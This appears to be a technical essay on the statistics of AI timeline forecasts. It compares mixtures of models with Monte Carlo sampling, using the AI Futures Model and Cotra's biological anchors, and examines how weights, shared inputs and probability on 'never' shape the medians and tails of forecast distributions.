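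The time-horizon method works as before. The revenue method also derives the requirement from an extrapolated trend, the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. The project fits revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected a slowdown soon, so their median estimates for current growth were five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it first had an Automated Coder.

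Uplift works in the opposite direction. The forecaster specifies how quickly uplift minus one is doubling today, which fixes the remaining free quantity, and the model then outputs the requirement.

Each forecaster ran the three methods separately and mixed the results with personal weights. They gave uplift the most weight, partly because the value that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for time horizon or revenue. Uplift also seems to grow more nearly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute than time horizon does. The forecasters thought time horizon was easier to measure than uplift, and revenue was a less direct measure of coding ability. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post quoted the model's website as giving uplift a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's mixture.

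Readers questioned the newer methods. Several thought revenue was an unreliable measure of capability, because wider adoption or generous financing can raise it without any gain in capability, and competition can hold it down while capability grows. Another objected to uplift because speeding up programmers, by any factor, does not show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI will take over coding work continuously until it does all of it, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how much work is left to automate.

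All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the team. Lifland and colleagues called this a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness but stressed that they remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo adopted the model's output but made the distribution slightly more confident because the three methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier because of a separate comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress at 75% of that scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

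Kokotajlo's median was then November 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put it in mid-2028, before the project added the uplift and revenue components. According to the reader's figures, the 80% interval for uplift alone spanned 54 months, from November 2026 to May 2031. Kokotajlo's final interval spanned 39 months. The other two components and his adjustment may each account for some of the narrowing.

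### What agreement is worth

Kokotajlo had to add the extra confidence by hand because mixing distributions cannot produce it. For any span of dates, the mixture's probability is the weighted average of the components' probabilities, so if no component has 80% of its probability in a span shorter than four years, the mixture can't either. Mixing three identical curves gives the same curve, whatever the weights. Using the geometric mean of odds wouldn't help, since three forecasts of 10% still combine to 10%.

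A rule that does reward agreement treats each method as a separate measurement of the same unknown date. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a log scale, with standard deviations $s_k$, and the forecaster has no strong prior view, the combined standard deviation $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \sum_k \frac{1}{s_k^2}$$

The measurement rule multiplies the density curves together and rescales the product. Suppose three methods each give the fast model's distribution, with a median of 6 years and $s_k = 0.627$. A mixture leaves the 80% interval at 2.7 to 13.4 years, while the measurement rule reduces $s$ to 0.362 and narrows the interval to 3.8 to 9.5 years. The narrower interval is justified if the methods' errors are independent, because three independent errors would seldom all be large and in the same direction.

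The assumption that the methods' errors are independent is the weak point, because the methods may share inputs. Suppose $T = G/g$, where $G$ is the effective compute still needed and $g$ is the yearly gain, and the three methods estimate $G$ separately but use the same $g$. If their errors about $G$ are independent, their agreement reduces the standard deviation of $\ln G$ from 0.316 to 0.182 but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about $g$. The interval for $T$ becomes 2.9 to 12.5 years, hardly narrower than the mixture's.

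In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters calibrate the trends against today's growth in effective compute, so an error in today's growth rate should partly cancel, but an error about how that growth will change later does not. All three methods use the same equations for how much automation speeds up research, and the same series for future compute and human labour. Halstead described those series as somewhat rough and said the team had not updated them since December 2025. If they are wrong, all three methods will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

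The methods also share a forecaster. Kokotajlo stressed that he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and that the team calculated the results only afterwards. This rules out deliberate matching, but someone who expects fast progress may still set the doubling time, revenue threshold and horizon requirement all slightly low without seeing a date. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

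Close agreement can be a sign of shared errors. If two methods had independent errors as large as the fast model's spread, their medians would differ by a factor of more than 1.8 about half the time. When the medians of several methods are much closer together than their stated uncertainty implies, either the methods share most of their errors or the forecasters made the individual intervals too wide, and only overly wide intervals would justify more confidence.

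Still, the three methods can fail separately in some ways. Company staff may overstate uplift without affecting revenue, and a change in financing would not affect time horizons. Agreement among the methods should therefore raise confidence somewhat, and Kokotajlo's "slightly more confident" seems about right. Halstead, who used the same three methods, widened his distribution instead.

The shared equations in the model did poorly in an early test. They determine how much AI accelerates research, which is what the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November concerns. All three ways of setting the coding requirement use these equations, so agreement among them could not have ruled out the poor result.

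The team responded with new methods, this time for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A linear extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it included parameter uncertainty. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gave a median of February 2027 when the team kept only runs that matched the November speed-up. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well made the dates later, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly. These dates are again fairly close together, but several of the methods rely on METR's estimate of the recent pace or on Anthropic's own reports, so an error in either source would shift more than one date.

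## When the two operations agree and when they diverge

A mixture of several models gives exactly the same curve as Monte Carlo sampling from one larger model if the larger model contains a switch, which is a parameter with a few discrete values that each select a different set of equations.

The proof is short. Suppose there are $K$ models. Model $k$ turns its inputs $\theta_k$ into a date $T_k(\theta_k)$. Its forecaster draws those inputs from a distribution $p_k$, which gives the cumulative curve $F_k(t)$. The larger model adds a switch $M$. Each run first draws $M$, with $P(M=k)=w_k$, then draws $\theta_k$ from $p_k$ and records the date. Every run has exactly one value of $M$, so

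$$P(T \le t) = \sum_k P(M=k)\,P(T \le t \mid M=k) = \sum_k w_k F_k(t)$$

which is the mixture formula.

The proof relies on three conditions. First, the switch keeps one value for the whole run, since otherwise $P(T \le t \mid M=k)$ would not equal $F_k(t)$. Second, the switch's probabilities equal the mixture's weights. Third, when the switch selects model $k$, the inputs follow the distribution that model $k$ would use alone. The models' equations can otherwise differ in any way. If two models share an input, they can use the same random draw of it or separate draws, because each run uses only one of the models.

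Draper reaches the same result by treating the entire model, structure and parameters together, as one unknown to average over. With only a few candidate structures, his integral over structures becomes a weighted sum.

The equivalence also works in reverse, because a sampled model is already a mixture of many models with fixed numbers. In the model $T = G/g$, a forecaster could fix $g$ at each of its possible values, find the distribution of dates that comes from $G$ alone, and average those distributions, weighting each by the probability of its $g$. If two forecasts differ in width, it is because of which assumptions the forecasters allowed to vary, and how.

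### Biological anchors

Cotra's biological anchors forecast combined both operations. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She considered six hypotheses about how many operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms:

| Hypothesis | Basis of the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
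|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human brain, from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | feedback after 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
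| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | all six are too low | | 10% |

The medians come from *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*, Epoch AI's guide to the report. The guide reverses the short-horizon and long-horizon weights. Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

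The three network hypotheses assume a neural network that does roughly ten times as much computation per second as the human brain. They differ in how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program learning the video game StarCraft may get none until it finishes a ten-minute game. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

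To turn requirements into dates, she forecast how much compute developers could afford. The price would halve about every 2.5 years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would also reduce the requirement. If $C_k$ is the requirement under hypothesis $k$ and $A_k(t)$ is what developers can afford in year $t$, converted to its equivalent with 2020 algorithms, then

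$$P(T \le t) = \sum_k w_k\,P\big(C_k \le A_k(t)\big)$$

One run of the equivalent simulation picks a hypothesis, draws a requirement from it and finds the first year in which developers can afford it. If $A_k(t)$ were the same for every hypothesis, Cotra could have mixed the requirements before converting the result into dates. Her forecasts of prices and spending were common to all six hypotheses, but Epoch AI notes that her limit on algorithmic progress depended on the hypothesis, so the conversion has to use each hypothesis's own limit.

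The 10% for "none of these" acts as a seventh setting of the switch. A run with that setting gets no date from any of the six hypotheses. If there were no other way to reach the milestone, the cumulative curve could never rise above 90%.

The network hypotheses also show how arbitrary the division between sampling and mixing can be. They cover adjacent ranges of one quantity, the time until feedback, and Cotra spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. The distribution of training requirements would have been the same if she had described them as one hypothesis with a single uncertain parameter that had a 31% chance of falling between 1 and 1,000 seconds, a 46% chance of falling between 1,000 and a million, and a 23% chance of falling between a million and a billion.

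In her interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that people's timelines had been artificially bimodal before her report. Some expected human-level AI as soon as a computer as powerful as the brain was cheap, and others thought it was perhaps 70 years away. Her intermediate hypotheses filled the gap and gave a distribution with one peak, unlike the mixture of the fast and slow models in the previous section, which had two.

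### Averaging the assumption instead of the forecasts

If a forecaster can't decide between several assumptions, putting their average into one model generally gives a different answer from a mixture of the forecasts made under each assumption.

Take the milestone that needs $G = 6$ more factors of ten of effective compute, with the first taking one year ($g = 1$). Let each further factor of ten take $r$ times as long as the last. Then

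$$T = \frac{1}{g}\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{G-1}\right) = \frac{1}{g}\cdot\frac{r^G - 1}{r - 1}$$

for $r \ne 1$, and $T = G/g$ for $r = 1$. A value below 1 means that progress accelerates. Suppose the forecaster gives equal probability to three values:

| | $r$ | Arrival in years |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| Steady | 1 | 6.0 |
| Slowing | 1.2 | 9.9 |
| Average of the three values of $r$ | 1.017 | 6.3 |

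Choosing one value of $r$ at random in each run gives 4.2, 6.0 or 9.9 years, each with a one-third chance. Running the model with the average $r$ gives 6.3 years every time. The chance of arrival within five years is one in three with the mixture and zero with the averaged input. The mixture's average is also later, at 6.7 years, because slow growth delays the milestone by more than fast growth brings it forward, and averaging $r$ first loses part of that asymmetry.

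This error comes from averaging the assumption before the equations have turned it into a date. Replacing $r$ with a continuous range doesn't cause it, as long as each run draws its own value. The model behind *AI 2027* likewise drew a growth pattern at random for each run. The error is hard to spot when $G$ and $g$ are also uncertain, because their variation makes the averaged version's curve smooth and wide too.

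Averaging can look harmless in the biological anchors model because the weighted average of the exponents in the table, leaving out "none of these", is about 34.5, almost exactly the medium-horizon median. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, similarly reports that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest cancel out. But a single requirement of $10^{34.5}$ operations would leave no chance that $10^{28}$ is enough, whereas the lifetime hypothesis alone gives that a probability of 2.5%.

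Cotra saw a similar pattern when she gave the hypotheses equal weights. The median hardly changed, because equal weights move the average exponent only from 34.5 to 34.2. But the probabilities of arrival within five or ten years were quite different, because the weight of the lifetime hypothesis roughly tripled. She told Filan that these early probabilities mattered more to her employer, Open Philanthropy, although she had most confidence in the median. So a stable median is weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

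### Drawing the switch more than once

A simulation usually advances in small steps, and a programmer can easily write it to randomly choose the model at every step instead of once before the run. Each run then mixes the models over time, and their differences largely average out.

Suppose a fast model takes one year for each of the six factors of ten, and a slow model takes five years for each. With one draw per run and equal weights, half the runs finish in year 6 and half in year 30. If the simulation instead draws a model afresh for every factor of ten, the arrival date is

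$$T = 6 + 4B$$

where $B$ is the number of slow steps out of six. About 78% of runs now finish between years 14 and 22, a period in which neither model ever predicts arrival. Only one run in 64 finishes in year 6, and one in 64 in year 30. The mean is still 18 years, but the standard deviation falls from 12 years to 4.9.

Redrawing the switch every week gives yet another answer. Progress is 1 factor of ten a year under the fast model and 0.2 under the slow model, so it averages 0.6 a year and nearly every run finishes close to year 10. The result now depends on the length of a simulation step, which the forecaster probably chose for convenience.

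Repeated draws are correct when the quantity they represent changes during the run. Investment, for example, may be high one year and low the next, and such changes partly cancel over a decade. But if current methods lack an essential idea, they lack it every week until someone finds it. Similarly, all the tosses of a coin share one bias, and drawing a new bias for each toss would make the total number of heads look much more predictable than it is.

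### Giving every model the same inputs

Modelers often standardize inputs before comparing models to see how much of a disagreement comes from the equations. But the standardized versions are generally the wrong components for a mixture.

For example, suppose two forecasters both use $T = G/g$. One thinks the gap is 6 factors of ten and effective compute gains 1 factor a year, so she expects 6 years. The other thinks current benchmarks overstate both how fast AI is progressing and how close it is to the target. He puts the gap at 15 factors and the yearly gain at 0.5, which gives 30 years. An equal mixture has half its probability at each date.

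An analyst who wants a common $g$ might use the average, 0.75. The forecasts become 8 and 20 years, so half the distance between them disappears. He might instead keep both values of $g$ but draw them independently of $G$. This gives four equally likely dates:

| | $g = 1$ | $g = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $G = 6$ | 6 years | 12 years |
| $G = 15$ | 15 years | 30 years |

Half the runs now combine one forecaster's gap with the other's pace, a pairing neither proposed. $G$ and $g$ each take the same values as before, but the analyst has discarded the connection between them. In Draper's notation, the mixture requires $p(\theta \mid S)$, the distribution of the parameters given a structure, but the analyst has used one distribution of $g$ for both structures.

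Inputs with the same name may mean different things in two models, as with the doubling time of coding uplift in Kokotajlo's three-number formula and in the full AI Futures Model.

Rival models can reasonably share an input when their differences don't affect it. The evolution and lifetime hypotheses don't imply different prices for computer chips, so Cotra had good reason to use one price forecast for both.

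### Updating the weights when nothing arrives

The mixture and the simulation with a switch also have to respond to evidence the same way. In the two-model example from the previous section, with medians of 6 and 30 years, ten years without arrival raised the slow model's weight from 50% to 82%.

A simulation with a switch makes this correction without a separate calculation. Suppose the forecaster made 10,000 runs, about 5,000 with each model. If the milestone hasn't arrived after ten years, she discards the runs in which it had arrived by then. About 1,040 of the fast model's runs and 4,690 of the slow model's remain, so 82% of the remaining runs are slow. The remaining fast runs also tend to have larger gaps or slower growth than the fast model's average run, so discarding runs has updated the parameters as well as the weights.

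With a mixture, a forecaster can miss the change in weights. She might ask each modeling team to revise its own forecast in year 10 and then average the revised forecasts with the original weights. Even if both teams revise correctly, the combined result is wrong:

| Forecast made in year 10 | Weights updated | Weights kept at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 15 | 21% | 38% |
| Median | year 27 | year 18 |

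The original weights give too much probability to early arrival because they don't reflect how badly the fast model predicted the past decade. Conditioning the whole mixture on ten years without arrival gives the first column, exactly as the simulation does.

The same rule applies to evidence other than a missing milestone. If $x$ stands for the evidence, Draper writes the new weights as

$$p(S_k \mid x) = c\,p(S_k)\,p(x \mid S_k)$$

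where $c$ makes them sum to one. A model gains weight when it gave the evidence a higher probability than its rivals did. He suggests a further check for forecasts of time series. The forecaster goes back to several past dates, predicts what was then the future, and adjusts the initial weights until the predictions are well calibrated. The AI milestone itself has no past arrivals to test against, so a timeline forecaster would have to use intermediate quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue or spending on compute.

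Davidson's semi-informative priors model needs a rule for how much each failed trial should lower the chance that the next one succeeds. Epoch AI describes how a forecaster can put weights on several such rules within the model and update those weights as failures accumulate.

Cotra applied similar reasoning to the low end of her requirements. She argued to Filan that if a transformative model had cost only a million dollars to train in 2020, someone would almost certainly have trained it already. If it had cost \$30 billion, she could infer little from its absence. She reduced the probabilities gradually between those extremes. This adjustment applied to cheap requirements under any hypothesis, but it counted most against the lifetime hypothesis, which she also doubted because existing systems had always taken longer than humans to learn a task.

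A model that a forecaster left out has a weight of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Draper cites this principle, known as Cromwell's rule, as a reason to start with a broad set of structures. Cotra's 10% weight on "none of these" gives some protection. If that option means no arrival before 2050, and her overall forecast gives a 47% chance of arrival by then, reaching 2050 without transformative AI would raise that weight to $0.10/0.53$, or 19%. But the forecaster would still need a new model to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

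### Splitting the variance

The equivalence also gives a way to measure how much of a mixture's spread comes from disagreement between its models. Let model $k$ have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and let $\mu = \sum_k w_k \mu_k$ be the mean of the mixture. For any date that comes from model $k$,

$$T - \mu = (T - \mu_k) + (\mu_k - \mu)$$

Squaring this produces a cross term, $2(T - \mu_k)(\mu_k - \mu)$, which averages to zero because dates from model $k$ are centred on $\mu_k$. The average squared distance from $\mu$ is therefore $\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2$ for model $k$. Averaging over the models gives

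$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k(\mu_k - \mu)^2 = E[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid M)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[T \mid M])$$

The first term is the within-model variance and the second is the between-model variance.

In the two-model example, it is convenient to apply the formula to $\ln T$, since both models are lognormal:

| | Calculation | Variance of $\ln T$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
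| Within models | $\tfrac12(0.627^2) + \tfrac12(0.715^2)$ | 0.45 | 41% |
| Between models | $\tfrac14(\ln 30 - \ln 6)^2$ | 0.65 | 59% |
| Total | | 1.10 | 100% |

A forecaster who samples only the fast model finds a variance of $0.627^2 = 0.39$. That model has a weight of one half, so it contributes only 0.20 to the total variance, or 18%. Her runs don't measure the slow model's variance or the distance between the two models. As Draper points out, choosing one structure and treating it as known sets the between-model term to zero.

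However, adding a model can also reduce the variance. The within-model term is an average, so adding a second model with the same centre and a narrower spread would lower the total variance. The between-model share also depends on the weights. If the fast model had 90% of the weight in this example, that share would fall from 59% to 37%.

The between-model share also depends on the scale. It is only 32% when time is measured in years instead of logarithms, because the slow model's long tail of late dates dominates the variance. Neither figure is more correct. The logarithmic scale suits a forecaster whose estimates are usually off by a factor, because it treats a delay from 5 to 10 years as equal to one from 20 to 40. If a model gives any probability to "never", the variance is infinite on both scales and the formula is no longer useful.

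A more serious limitation is that if all the models use the same fixed value for an input, an error in that value contributes to neither term. Cotra used single paths for compute prices and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten cites the researcher Marius Hobbhahn's objection that treating such quantities as fixed made the forecast overconfident.

The objection turned out to be important. According to the retrospective, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she expected. At a constant pace, covering twelve factors of ten would take about 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the actual one. The medians of her six hypotheses have a weighted standard deviation of about 3 factors of ten, which is less than six years of growth at the assumed rate. Critics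 focused mostly on the choice of anchor, but the error in the shared growth rate moved the date further, and reweighting the anchors could not have corrected it.

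## How each operation shapes the early and late tails

Variance measures the overall spread of a distribution, but readers can infer little about the tails from it. Two forecasts with the same median can differ a thousandfold in the probability they assign to arrival more than sixty years away.

### Late dates in a single model

Take $T = G/g$ with the gap fixed at $G = 6$ factors of ten, so that only the yearly gain $g$ is uncertain. Arrival takes more than $t$ years exactly when $g$ is below $6/t$:

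$$P(T > t) = P\left(g < \frac{6}{t}\right)$$

The late tail of $T$ therefore comes from low values of $g$. Arrival takes more than 60 years only if $g$ is below 0.1, which means effective compute grows by less than 26% a year.

If $g$ is uniform between 0 and 2, the chance that it falls below $x$ is $x/2$, so $P(T > t) = 3/t$ for any $t$ above 3. That leaves 5% beyond 60 years and 1% beyond 300. The mean is infinite:

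$$E[T] = \frac12\int_0^2 \frac{6}{g}\,dg = \infty$$

In a simulation, the average date would never converge. A single draw of $g = 0.0002$ gives 30,000 years, which adds three years to the average of 10,000 runs. The median stays at 6 years.

Other distributions for $g$ with the same median give very different tails:

| Distribution of $g$ | $T$ above 12 years | Above 30 | Above 60 | Mean of $T$ |
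|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 2 | 25% | 10% | 5% | infinite |
| Triangular, 0 to 2, peak at 1 | 12.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 8.3 years |
| Lognormal, 80% interval 0.5 to 2 | 10% | 0.15% | 0.001% | 6.9 years |
| Uniform, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 years |

The late tail depends on how much probability lies close to $g = 0$, where progress stalls. The first distribution has the same density down to zero. The triangular density shrinks in proportion to $g$, so the tail of $T$ falls as $18/t^2$. The lognormal density vanishes much faster, leaving a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that $T$ exceeds 60 years. Restoring the uncertainty in $G$ raises that to about 1 in 8,000. A lower bound of 0.5 on $g$ rules out any date after year 12, and Kwa's bounded inputs limit his late dates in a similar way.

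An 80% interval for $g$ doesn't determine the late tail. Suppose a forecaster keeps the lognormal's 10% chance that $g$ is below 0.5 but spreads it evenly between 0 and 0.5. The 80% interval is unchanged, yet the chance of a wait longer than 60 years rises to 2%, about 2,000 times the lognormal figure. She can't tell which version is right from data on years of fast growth, so if she chose the lognormal for convenience, her late tail is also a choice of convenience.

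A bell curve for $g$ causes a different problem. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives a 2.3% chance that $g$ is zero or negative. The milestone never arrives in those runs, but the formula returns a negative waiting time when $g$ is negative. A script that sorts the runs by date without correcting these negative times will place those runs among the earliest arrivals.

Climate scientists have dealt with the same arithmetic. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, wrote it as

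$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta T_0}{1-f}$$

where $\Delta T_0$, about 1.2°C, is the warming without feedbacks and $f$ is the combined strength of feedbacks such as clouds. Here $1-f$ plays the role of $g$. In their illustration, $f$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The central value gives 3.4°C of warming. One standard deviation less feedback gives 2.5°C, and one more gives 5.5°C, so a symmetric input produces a skewed output.

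Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that, in the same framework, a smaller spread in the feedbacks reduces the uncertainty almost proportionally. They disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. Better measurement can shrink an extreme tail while hardly changing the probability of moderately bad outcomes. If the standard deviation of $f$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 with the mean at 0.65, the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C stays at 18%, which supports Roe and Baker, but the chance of more than 8°C, including runaway cases with $f$ above 1, falls from 16% to 2%.

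Roe and Baker acknowledged that their extreme tail came from choosing a bell curve for $f$, but the tail also depends on the equation. They examined feedbacks that change with temperature and found the effect negligible. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) argues that this analysis was still effectively linear and so could not justify general conclusions about climate models.

In the timeline example, $T = 6/g$ assumes that a slow pace stays slow forever. Suppose instead that researchers have a constant 5% annual rate of finding a breakthrough that delivers the milestone at once. With the uniform distribution for $g$, the tail becomes

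$$P(T > t) = \frac{3}{t}\,e^{-0.05t}$$

and the chance of a wait longer than 60 years drops from 5% to 0.25%. The distribution of $g$ is the same as before.

### Early dates in a single model

An early date usually needs several inputs to be favourable together, though none of them has to be extreme. In the full fast model, with both $G$ and $g$ lognormal, the chance of arrival within two years is 4%. Fixing only $G$, at 6, lowers that chance to 2%, and fixing only $g$, at 1, lowers it to 0.03%. The most likely way to reach the milestone in year 2 is a gap of about 4.5 factors of ten and a gain of about 2.3 a year. A gap that small has a 1 in 5 chance, and a gain that large 1 in 15.

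This makes the early tail sensitive to the correlation between $\ln G$ and $\ln g$. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the 4% to 1%, because small gaps then tend to come with slow progress, while a correlation of −0.5 raises the 4% to 7%.

Omitting a requirement from a model makes early arrival look too likely. If the milestone needs three independent advances, each with a 20% chance of coming within five years, the chance of all three arriving by then is only 0.8%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a missing requirement to its simulation of "takeoff", the period of rapid progress after the Automated Coder. Developers have to train a new model before they benefit from better software, and including that step made very fast takeoffs less likely.

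Accelerating growth can produce early dates even when the gap is enormous. In the previous section's example, the first factor of ten took one year, and each later one took 0.85 times as long as the one before. Six factors of ten took 4.2 years. Twelve would take 5.7 years, and infinitely many would take only 6.7.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found this property in the time-horizon model behind *AI 2027*. In its accelerating version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

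$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

which never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$. The central estimate of $T_0$ was 4.5 months, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

Lifland set the requirement for a superhuman coder at a horizon of 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from the model's starting point of 15 minutes. Those doublings take 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would add 36 more doublings but only 8 more months.

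A Reddit user ran the published simulation, which also included speed-ups from automation, with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The forecasters had given roughly 40% probability to accelerating growth and roughly 40% to a constant doubling time. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, 52 doublings would take almost 20 years without the speed-ups from automation, so the peak in 2026 presumably came from the runs with accelerating growth.

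titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period. But the test shows that the early peak was almost no evidence about how capable AI already was. It depended mostly on $T_0$ and $\alpha$, and the original version fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 with no uncertainty. Halving $\alpha$ would have doubled the 45-month limit. The 80% interval for $T_0$ started at 2.5 months, so one accelerating run in ten could cross any gap in 25 months or less.

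### The slowest and fastest components

A mixture's late tail is the weighted average of its components' late tails. None of the terms is negative, so for any component $j$,

$$P(T > t) = \sum_k w_k P_k(T > t) \ \ge\ w_j P_j(T > t)$$

The other models can reduce the weight of a slow model's tail but can't cancel it. The same inequality holds for early dates, with $P(T \le t)$ in place of $P(T > t)$.

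In the two-model example, with medians of 6 and 30 years and equal weights, the chance of a wait longer than 40 years is

$$\tfrac12(0.12\%) + \tfrac12(34.4\%) \approx 17\%$$

and the slow model supplies more than 99% of it. The chance of arrival within three years is 7%, almost all of it from the fast model.

Even a small weight on the slow model has a large effect on the late percentiles:

| Weight of the slow model | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
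|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years | 13 years | 26 years |
| 10% | 6.5 | 20 | 75 |
| 20% | 7.3 | 31 | 97 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 55 | 130 |

With a 10% weight, the slow model moves the median by six months and the 99th percentile by almost fifty years. A forecaster who cares about late dates therefore needs to choose a weight of that size carefully, even though the choice has little effect on the median.

Reliability engineers describe the same effect using the hazard, which is the rate of arrival at a given time if the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose two equally weighted models have constant hazards of 10% and 1% a year. The mixture's hazard starts at 5.5% a year. After 30 years without arrival, the first model's weight has fallen to 6% and the mixture's hazard to 1.6% a year, although neither model's hazard has changed. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) derives the rule that the mixture's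 hazard is the average of the component hazards, using weights updated for the time passed without arrival.

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) describes how this effect can mislead anyone who pools data on hard drives. If some drive models fail at a high constant rate and others at a low one, the weak drives fail first. Drives in the pooled data then appear to become more reliable with age, even though no individual drive does. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a lower chance of arrival in each later decade may simply expect to have lost confidence in the fast model by then, without thinking that progress will become harder.

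Very late dates come from the slowest component that can still produce them. *Properties and Applications of some Distributions derived from Frullani's integral* (2014) proves a version of this for a continuous range of components, which helps explain the tail of a sampled model. When $g$ is uniform between 0 and 2, every run longer than 60 years has $g$ below 0.1, just as nearly every wait longer than 40 years in the two-model mixture comes from the slow model.

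All of this assumes that the models are rival accounts and only one applies. If they were separate routes to the milestone, as whole brain emulation is in Epoch AI's comparison, a wait longer than 40 years would require both routes to be slow. If the routes were independent, the chance of that would be the product of the two models' chances, about 0.04% instead of 17%. The hard-drive study makes the same distinction between a drive that belongs to one of several groups and a drive exposed to several failure mechanisms at once.

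### Probability on "never"

Suppose a forecaster adds a component in which the milestone never arrives and gives it weight $w$. If $F_1$ is the original cumulative curve, the new one is

$$F(t) = (1-w)\,F_1(t)$$

It levels off at $1-w$. To reach a cumulative probability of $p$, the original curve now has to reach $p/(1-w)$, which is impossible if $p$ is more than $1-w$. The effect on the fast model is:

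| Probability of "never" | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 years | 13 years |
| 5% | 6.3 | 17 |
| 9% | 6.5 | 25 |
| 9.9% | 6.5 | 41 |
| 10% or more | 6.5 or later | none |

Raising the weight on "never" from 5% to 9% moves the 90th percentile from 17 years to 25, and at 10% there is no finite 90th percentile. The distribution of arrival times, assuming the milestone does arrive, stays the same throughout. A reader who sees only the 90th percentile could easily conclude that the forecaster had found new reasons to expect a long delay.

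A forecast is clearer when it gives the probability of "never" separately and calculates percentiles only from the cases in which the milestone arrives. Every row in the table would then have a median of 6 years and a 90th percentile of 13 years. The forecaster has to say whether her percentiles include the runs in which the milestone never arrives, because discarding those runs restricts the percentiles to the other cases without any warning.

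A simulation with an end date can't distinguish "never" from "very late". For example, the 90th percentile in the samples from Davidson's model is "2100 or later", which includes both.

### Tails adjusted by hand

In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, which lengthened the wait by a third, from about 4.9 years to 6.5. Lengthening every wait by a third would have moved the model's 90th percentile from 2062 to about 2074, but he put it at 2085. Roughly half of the 23-year shift therefore reflects a general delay, and the rest is extra probability on very late dates. Lifland didn't present this split, which is calculated from his published figures.

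His tail then changed proportionally less than his median. By August 2026 his median was two and a half years earlier, and roughly half of that change had already appeared in the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update. The wait to his median had nearly halved, while the wait to his 90th percentile had fallen only from 59 years to 44. The comparison is imperfect because the group had since made its forecasts conditional on nobody slowing development.

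Lifland cited his experience with the *AI 2027* model to justify adding time for unknown mistakes. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while he had said 2030, and he later thought 2030 looked better. This is weak evidence, because he was judging one forecast by later forecasts rather than by an actual arrival. The acceleration METR estimated in November 2026 was then a surprise in the other direction, toward an earlier arrival.

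When Kokotajlo widened his distribution that December, he gave about a 9% chance that AI progress would go "crazy" by the end of 2026 and about a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

Halstead's August 2026 cuts, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, are easier to express as a mixture. Suppose he had added a component in which nothing arrives before 2035, with weight $w$. The two dates imply

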